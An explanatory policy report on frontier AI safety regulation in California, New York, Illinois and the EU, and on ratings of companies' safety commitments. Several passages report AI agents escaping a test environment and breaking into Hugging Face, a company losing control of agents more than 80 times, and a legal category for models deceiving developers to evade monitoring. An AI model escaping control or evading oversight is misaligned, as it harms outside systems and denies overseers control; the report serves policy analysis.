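1. Using national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices
2. Setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing for them
3. Applying safeguards based on the results
4. Reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. Using outsiders to assess the risks and safeguards
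6. Updating the framework
7. Protecting unreleased model weights
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. Making sure that staff carry out the framework
10. Managing risks from its own use of its models, including models that get round oversight

The first item requires a company to explain how it approaches shared standards, but the act doesn't require it to adopt any. A developer could satisfy this item by writing that it consults ISO 31000 for vocabulary. If it wrote that it would follow ISO/IEC 42001 in full and later stopped doing so, it could be breaking the law. A voluntary standard can therefore become binding on a company that commits to it in its framework.

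The act makes a promise legally enforceable but doesn't make it any clearer. The state could easily enforce a deadline for a report, but to enforce OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, it would have to show that OpenAI broke the promise in judging what was sufficient.

### What the state and the public get to see

Much of the information SB 53 requires goes only to the government. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

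These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary every year, so the public may learn how many incidents there were but not which companies had them. Developers can also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

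Staff are another source of information. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

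The weakness is that the act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A billing engineer who notices a disabled safeguard is probably not covered, although California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations. Lawmakers also amended the bill to remove contractors from the protections, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments for narrowing who is eligible.

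Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. A company can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for missing documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements or failure to follow its own framework. The bill originally set the maximum at $10 million.

### The July attack that SB 53 missed

SB 53's first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack, although it triggered none of the law's disclosure rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

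The definition of a "critical safety incident" explains why. It has four parts:

- Someone gains access to model weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

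The July attack caused no known deaths or injuries, and there were no reports of damage near $1 billion. The clause on deception comes closest to applying because it doesn't require harm, but a prosecutor would have had to show both that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe. The Assembly analysis shows that lawmakers had narrowed some of the other categories to incidents that cause harm. That spares companies from reporting every minor fault, but the state may not learn of a near miss, when a warning would be most useful.

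Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called its failure to cover the attack a mistake, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That wording would cover what happened to Hugging Face, but not agents that took over OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models getting round internal security.

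In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California agencies to develop AI safety regulations, two years after vetoing a tougher bill (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Each year, starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier models and developers.

### New York and Illinois

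New York and Illinois have copied most of California's design, with some important changes.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it apply? | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| How soon must a company report a serious incident? | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
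| Does it require an outside audit? | No | No | Yes, every year |
| Does it protect whistleblowers? | Yes, some employees | No | Yes |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, its penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also defined large developers by computing power. An amendment cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million and adopted California's $500 million revenue test. The final version also has no audit requirement or whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

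New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules under the act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers will help pay for this oversight. The office may matter more than the size of the fines because it could, without waiting for a new statute, fix a gap like the one California found in July, if the act gives it enough authority on that point.

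Illinois requires more checking. From 2028, large developers will need an independent audit every year, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Incident reports will go to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The value of the audits will depend on who counts as an independent auditor, which is also a problem with the White House accord.

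Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because frontier model developers will operate in all of them. A company would find it simplest to meet the strictest rule on each point everywhere. It could plan to report every serious incident within 72 hours and hire one auditor whose work satisfied Illinois.

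### How the EU divides the work

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of what they trained the model on. The Act relaxes some of these duties for open-source models.

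Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, including with staged attacks, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on. These duties apply regardless of revenue, so a small company with a very large model is covered.

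The Act states these duties briefly and leaves the detail to shared documents. For example, it requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice sets deadlines for the initial report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. A company can't lengthen these deadlines by rewriting its own framework.

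The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two apply to all general-purpose models, and the third applies only to those with systemic risk. Signing the code does not guarantee that a company complies with the Act, but it may reduce the fine if the company breaks the law, because the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount.

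Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and xAI have the same legal duties as the other companies. Meta's refusal gives it more freedom in how it meets those duties, but probably more paperwork.

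A harmonised standard on testing frontier models would give companies stronger protection than the code, because following it would bring a presumption of conformity. But European committees have focused on high-risk systems, so for now the code is the main shared document for frontier models.

California applies the same idea on a smaller scale, to incident reporting. Its Office of Emergency Services can recognise federal reporting rules or guidance that are at least roughly as strict as the state's. If a developer declares that it will follow them, it counts as complying with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones, and it breaks California law if it fails to follow them.

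### What changed in August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model on the EU market or withdraw it, and impose fines. The duties began in August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make models released before then comply.

The reported delays to the AI Act give more time to companies that sell high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but not to the developers of the frontier models underneath those systems. The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The EU moved that date to December 2027 for most uses and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

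### Comparing the penalties for one company

A company with $30 billion in yearly revenue that releases a model without completing a test violates SB 53 if its framework promised the test. It violates the AI Act if it failed to evaluate the model adequately, whatever it had promised. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so this company could be fined up to $900 million.

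| | California | New York or Illinois, later violation | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $3 million | $900 million |
| Share of yearly revenue | 0.003% | 0.01% | 3% |
| Time the company takes to earn it | About 18 minutes | About 53 minutes | About 11 days |

Suppose waiting two weeks to finish the test would cost the company $40 million in lost sales. A single $1 million fine would not make the delay worthwhile, even if the company was certain to pay it. In the EU, where the maximum fine would be $900 million, the expected fine would exceed $40 million if the company had more than about a 4.4% chance of paying the maximum (40 ÷ 900).

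The gap may be smaller in practice. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so a company that skipped a promised test before each of 12 releases might be fined $12 million. The Commission would have to set any fine in proportion to the seriousness and length of the breach, and it could well choose much less than 3%. But the EU can withdraw a model from its market, which could cost the company more than the fine. SB 53's penalty clause gives California no similar power.

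### Federal pressure without a published rule

In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, so a company could in theory decline and release its model anyway.

On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of goods and technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic was allowed to restore them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that these actions amount to a licensing system in practice.

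This description seems fair. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks would take a large risk by refusing to share a model. For the invented company, losing even a tenth of its sales for that long would cost about $160 million, far more than any likely fine under SB 53.

A normal licensing system also has published conditions, but this one has very few. The government was still withholding details in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell which test results would lead the government to object, or whether it treats every company the same way. The federal approach has a very large penalty but almost no public text, unlike SB 53, which has a detailed text and small penalties.

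Congress could also weaken the state laws. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state and local laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced it. Where SB 53 conflicts with federal law, federal law already takes priority. A company planning for 2028 therefore can't be sure the state duties will still apply.

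### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, and not SB 53:

- *The Unfair Competition Law* prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models in secure environments under close monitoring, and that this was misleading.
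- *Public nuisance* covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone who relies on computers connected to the internet.

Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable. The complaint alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in an environment with known weaknesses, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which would be an offence under SB 53 if those policies were part of the company's legal framework.

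The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The complaint, quoted in Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), alleges that the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages.

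OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and its willingness to keep working with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes, which gives some support to his point that other labs share the problem. But that doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own precautions, which depends on what OpenAI said and did.

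The state wants a court order that makes OpenAI change its practices, any profits from the alleged violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation. The older laws could therefore cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's $1 million limit.

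The nuisance claim is harder to predict. Californian cities and counties used the same doctrine against makers of lead paint, who settled for $305 million in 2019 after a long legal fight. But lead paint was already in people's homes, whereas much of the danger in this case comes from attacks that have not happened yet. A court could accept that the July attack was serious and still doubt that testing AI models is a public nuisance.

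Four days before the state sued, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders because only public officials can collect civil penalties under that law. The case weakens OpenAI's objection that it was singled out, although the state has so far sued only OpenAI.

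### Can enforcement make companies promise less?

A law that punishes companies for breaking promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose company A promises ten safety checks and completes nine, while company B promises five and completes them all. A completed nearly twice as many checks, but only A broke its framework. A sensible lawyer would advise A to promise eight next year, or to change "we will" to "we may".

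The evidence that this has happened is weak. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped the language implying a pause, and enforceability may have been one consideration. But the company gave detailed reasons unrelated to the statute. It also promised regular Risk Reports with deadlines at the same time, which it probably wouldn't have done if its only aim had been to reduce legal risk.

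Companies can also put their legal commitments in a separate document from their voluntary ones, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A company that breaks a promise found only in the voluntary document may not have violated SB 53's duty to follow its framework. Readers should therefore check which document the company has named as its legal one before relying on a promise.

One benefit of this separation is that a company can set itself a difficult goal without risking a fine for missing it. But SB 53 still bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, and the Unfair Competition Law covers misleading claims more generally. SB 53 makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that honestly expected to finish a test by June and missed the date would have a good defence against a charge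 of misleading the public, though it might still have broken its framework if the framework included that date.

One solution is to set a minimum. SB 53 already requires frameworks to cover ten subjects, so a company can't leave out weight security altogether, but it can cover a subject in two vague sentences. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would require minimum standards for large developers' frameworks. If company B had to promise at least eight checks, it would gain much less from promising little. Choosing the eight would be hard, because lawmakers would have to decide which tests matter and keep the list up to date.

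The EU largely avoids the problem because a developer's legal duties don't depend on what it promises. A developer that deletes a test from its framework still has a duty to test the model. Companies instead have an incentive to argue for weaker wording in the shared code or to refuse to sign it, as Meta did. But they have to do this in public, and the duties in the Act stay the same if they lose the argument.

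Another answer is to treat today's frameworks as evidence for later rules. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to learn about AI risks while companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own methods and the government checks their claims. If three developers show that a test is practical, a state could require it from everyone, including the company that had promised least. This only works if the state has people who can check the claims, and Singer and colleagues think California still needs to get better at evaluating them.

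The small penalties also limit the problem. A company with $30 billion in revenue is unlikely to abandon a useful promise just to avoid a possible $1 million fine, and may worry more about what its staff and customers would think. Raising California's maximum fine to deter serious breaches would also give companies a stronger reason to promise less, so any increase would work best alongside a required minimum.

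## Testing whether companies keep their commitments

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own framework works only if someone can tell when the company has done so. Several groups now score AI companies on their safety commitments, but the scores often mix together how demanding a company's written commitments are, whether the company kept them, and whether that reduced the danger to the public.

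How demanding a commitment is, how often the company keeps it and whether it prevents accidents are separate questions, and the answers can differ a lot. Suppose a developer promises outside testing before every release, skips it for two of its ten models and never has a serious accident. The commitment is demanding, and the developer kept it 80% of the time. The clean record is weak evidence that the tests worked, because the developer might have avoided accidents without them.

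### How demanding are the texts?

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on risk management, has made the most detailed attempt to answer this. In a study by Stelling and colleagues, SaferAI researchers scored the twelve published company frameworks against 65 criteria, grouped into four equally weighted dimensions. The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion.

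| Dimension | What it covers | Median score | Score with every best provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding dangers and working out how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a limit on risk and turning it into measurable thresholds | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object, and what the public learns | 20% | 75% |

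Each criterion gets a score from 0%, if the framework never mentions the subject, to 100%, if its treatment is exemplary. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may" do it.

Meta scored about 41% for risk modelling, the highest of the twelve companies. This is a weighted average of its scores for publishing its risk models (50%, weight 40%), its method (39%, weight 40%) and having outsiders validate the models (25%, weight 20%), so 0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × 39 + 0.2 × 25 = 40.6. Risk modelling makes up 40% of the risk identification score, which makes up a quarter of the total, so it adds about four points to Meta's overall score. If Meta had matched the 50% that Anthropic, G42 and xAI each got for outside validation, its overall score would have risen by only half a point.

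The overall scores were low:

| Company | Score | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Amazon | 18% |
| OpenAI | 33% | xAI | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | Nvidia | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | Magic | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Naver | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Cohere | 8% |

The companies' ranking depends partly on how the dimensions are weighted. Without the governance dimension, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by about 33% to 29%, and Meta would overtake G42. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, as disclosed in the study. That is a reason to read the published explanations for G42's scores, though it doesn't mean its third place is wrong.

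The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't reflect the company's removal of pause language in February 2026. Two other companies lost points by revising their frameworks during the study. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that could review its decisions, but replaced them with an "appropriate governance function".

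Comparisons with older SaferAI ratings need more care. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower than they had the previous October. Some of the drop may have come from a change in method, because SaferAI had also given credit for research papers and model reports in the October round.

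### What would raise the scores

A company could score about 51%, nearly three times the median, by copying what others have already written. It could adopt G42's annual outside audits, Nvidia's regular safety drills, and OpenAI's board committee with the power to reverse decisions. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the company that scored best is outside the five that the study counts as frontier developers. The frontier developers may have something to learn from these companies, but a company whose models are far from dangerous may also find it easy to promise a lot.

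Some gaps would remain even if the companies copied each other's best practices. All twelve scored zero on letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and none scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet.

A company could also raise its score without becoming safer, because SaferAI checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company that set a precise threshold far too high would still earn points for having one.

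### Are standards from aviation and nuclear power fair?

SaferAI adapted its criteria from older high-risk industries, which had decades to develop their methods. One criterion is a numerical limit on risk, covering both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and all twelve companies scored zero on it. If nobody knows how to estimate the chance that a model escapes human control, a company that leaves the number out may be being honest. Early promises can also turn out to be badly designed, as Anthropic found with its promise to run tests every three months.

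The researchers accept much of this criticism. They call the criteria aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in such a new field. The criticism seems fairer for risk analysis than for governance. A company that adopted the best existing provision for each criterion would score 75% in governance but only 28% in risk analysis, which suggests that the methods for risk analysis may not exist yet. It seems fair to expect even a young industry to appoint risk officers and set up internal audits, since neither takes a scientific breakthrough and banks have done both for years. Yet the median company scored zero on having a risk officer.

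How much the low scores matter also depends on what a framework is for. Vague wording does little harm when the framework helps a company's staff learn as they go, but it is a bigger problem when a state uses the same framework to decide whether the company broke the law, as California now does.

### Did companies keep their White House promises?

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For each question, a company got a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers, and the whole team settled the 117 on which they disagreed.

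| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The average was about 53%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least 15 months before it. The top six were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time. Membership may have helped them, or companies that already took safety seriously may have been more likely to join.

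The scores for individual commitments are more useful than the totals. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of those eleven do little model development of their own, so the commitment was a poor fit for them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

Companies did best on marking AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92%, but many got full marks because they made no image or sound models. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%. Every question counts equally, and seven concern public reporting while only three concern the security of model weights, so a company that published a lot could still get a respectable total even if it did little to protect its weights.

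Wang and colleagues also scored generously by giving credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. They thought the wording of the commitments was too vague to support a stricter test. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

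The study also cannot show which actions resulted from the promises. Every company reported what its models could do, for example, but companies have a commercial reason to do that anyway.

### Did they keep their Seoul promises?

METR's list shows that twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories have published a framework. In February 2025, just after the deadline, a watchdog group called The Midas Project checked more of the pledge than publication alone. It found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had fallen short on at least one part, according to the press release *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short on Safety Promises* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025).

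That test is strict, because a company that met seven parts of the pledge and missed one would fail it, just like a company that did nothing. Counting published frameworks is a much more lenient test, since a company could pass by publishing an empty document. Meta passes the lenient test but failed the strict one. A claim that a company "kept" or "broke" its Seoul commitments therefore means little unless readers know which test was used.

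### Three disputed cases

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, a short report on the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google, which had called the March release experimental, replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. The Seoul commitments call for transparency but set no deadline for publishing test results, so they can be read either way.

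In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its draft framework to share evaluation results. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, responded that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card in August, along with a final framework that left out the draft's specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, which readers can't learn from the final framework alone.

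In February 2026, after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and therefore the law, by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cyberattacks, and the Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and that it had no evidence of this. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had complied with the law.

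In each case, people mostly agreed on what the company had released and when, but disagreed about what the promise required. Vague wording therefore makes a breach much harder to prove, in addition to earning a low score from SaferAI.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index covers all three questions. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of extremely capable AI), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

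The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford. Each expert graded only some domains and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six results.

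The table shows three of the domains. The frameworks grade is mostly about what companies wrote, the risk assessment grade about the tests they ran, and the current harms grade about how their products behaved.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C |
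| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | F | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The index's scorecard gives OpenAI an overall grade of C, but its text gives a C+, and both list the same score of 2.28. The gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which scored 2.01, deserves little weight.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud failed on risk assessment but did better than Meta on current harms, a difference the overall grade does not show. The experts credited Alibaba's models with good results on safety benchmarks and marked Meta down for harm to children on its services.

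The experts found that the frameworks' thresholds were rarely numerical and that outside oversight was weak. They objected that OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisers, and that xAI's framework doesn't link crossing a threshold to a decision about release. Four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or abandoned promises to pause. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". SaferAI's study, which supplied the indicators for the frameworks domain, put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the experts put them in the opposite order. The companies had updated their frameworks between the two assessments, and the experts also used their own judgment about what mattered most.

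### Does the institute's campaigning matter?

The Future of Life Institute campaigns as well as rating companies. Its home page has the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and asks visitors to take action. Two of the index's indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Even a very careful company could therefore lose credit for disagreeing with the institute's politics or not answering its survey.

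The effect on the ranking is probably small. Both indicators belong to the information sharing domain, and without it Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still be the top three, in the same order. The institute also publishes its evidence and leaves the grading to outsiders. But it chose the outsiders and the topics. One of those topics is existential safety, where no company got above a D+, which lowers every company's average. Someone who thinks that danger is remote could reasonably ignore that domain.

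The same caution applies to the experts' concern about defence contracts. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that this concern is an assessment of company policy and doesn't show that military use alone makes a model unsafe.

### What outsiders cannot see

All of these ratings depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. Companies rarely disclose how much they spend on protecting model weights, so the index could not cover that spending, and its ratings had to rely on official company reports being true. In the White House study, a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any.

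Suppose that 80 of 100 companies have a programme to catch employees who might steal model weights, but only 20 of them describe it in public, because the details could help a thief. A rating based on public documents would give a zero to the 80 companies that publish no description. Sixty of those companies have a programme, so three-quarters of the zeros would be wrong about what the company does.

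A company's silence is stronger evidence that it hasn't kept a commitment when it has no reason to keep quiet. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, works only if outsiders know about it, so it is hard to think of a good reason to keep one secret. Eight of the sixteen companies scored zero on this White House commitment. Silence is also stronger evidence when a company promised to publish a report by a certain date, because failing to publish it on time breaks the promise.

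Public evidence can also make a company look better than it is, because a developer can describe an excellent testing process and then skip it when a release is late. Audits, leaks and lawsuits are the main ways to find out whether a company's account is accurate. For example, California's suit against OpenAI alleges that the company lost control of agents far more often than it had disclosed.

### Did the risk fall?

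There is very little direct evidence on whether safety frameworks reduce risk. Stelling and colleagues say that better frameworks could improve safety substantially, assuming that higher-quality frameworks go with lower risk. Wang and colleagues found little evidence on whether voluntary or compulsory rules work better. METR's reviews of Anthropic come closer to direct evidence, but they assess how large a risk is, not whether Anthropic's policy reduced it.

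A company can score well on its safety documents and still have a serious incident. OpenAI came first in the White House study and second in SaferAI's, yet in July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face. This one attack doesn't prove that OpenAI's framework was useless, since things might have gone worse without it.

Catastrophes are too rare for counting them to show soon whether frameworks work. Suppose good frameworks cut each company's yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. Over five years, twelve companies with good frameworks would have about a 55% chance of no catastrophe (0.99⁶⁰), and twelve without them would have about a 30% chance (0.98⁶⁰). Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the frameworks worked, even if they had halved the risk.

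Researchers can measure the strength of safeguards much sooner. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which compares four leading models under identical conditions by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to get each one to help reliably with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. A company cannot improve its ranking by rewriting its framework, which is a big advantage over most ratings.

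Even this measures only part of the risk, because an attacker can switch to whichever capable model is easiest to misuse. The leaderboard also doesn't cover stolen weights or a model that escapes its developer's control. A single round of tests cannot show whether a framework caused a company to build better safeguards. Researchers would need to run the tests before and after companies change their frameworks, and compare the results with those of companies that didn't change theirs.

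## Learning from shared safety standards in other industries

Researchers have hardly any data on whether shared safety rules make AI companies safer, but they have decades of data from chemical plants, nuclear reactors and factories. Some of those industries relied on goodwill, while others had auditors, insurers or a regulator to pressure careless companies.

### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

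In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the US public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between individual companies and the industry, so even careful companies lost public trust. The main US trade association responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes that every member had to adopt.

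The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, members had to keep reducing waste, but the code didn't specify by how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled anyone for falling short.

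King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They used the toxic emissions reports that plants must send to the federal government, and weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were. A pound of the most toxic chemicals counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one.

They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size and type. They calculated expected emissions as α + β₁s + β₂s², where s is the plant's size, and estimated the constants separately for each line of business and year. This stopped a large plant from looking dirty only because it was large.

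Firms with higher emissions than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test of whether firms changed after joining or leaving. The study is therefore weak evidence that Responsible Care made pollution worse, but stronger evidence that it didn't help. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could have truthfully advertised a large reduction while falling behind its competitors.

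The results were much better for accidents than for pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. A second method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours.

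### What compulsory certification added

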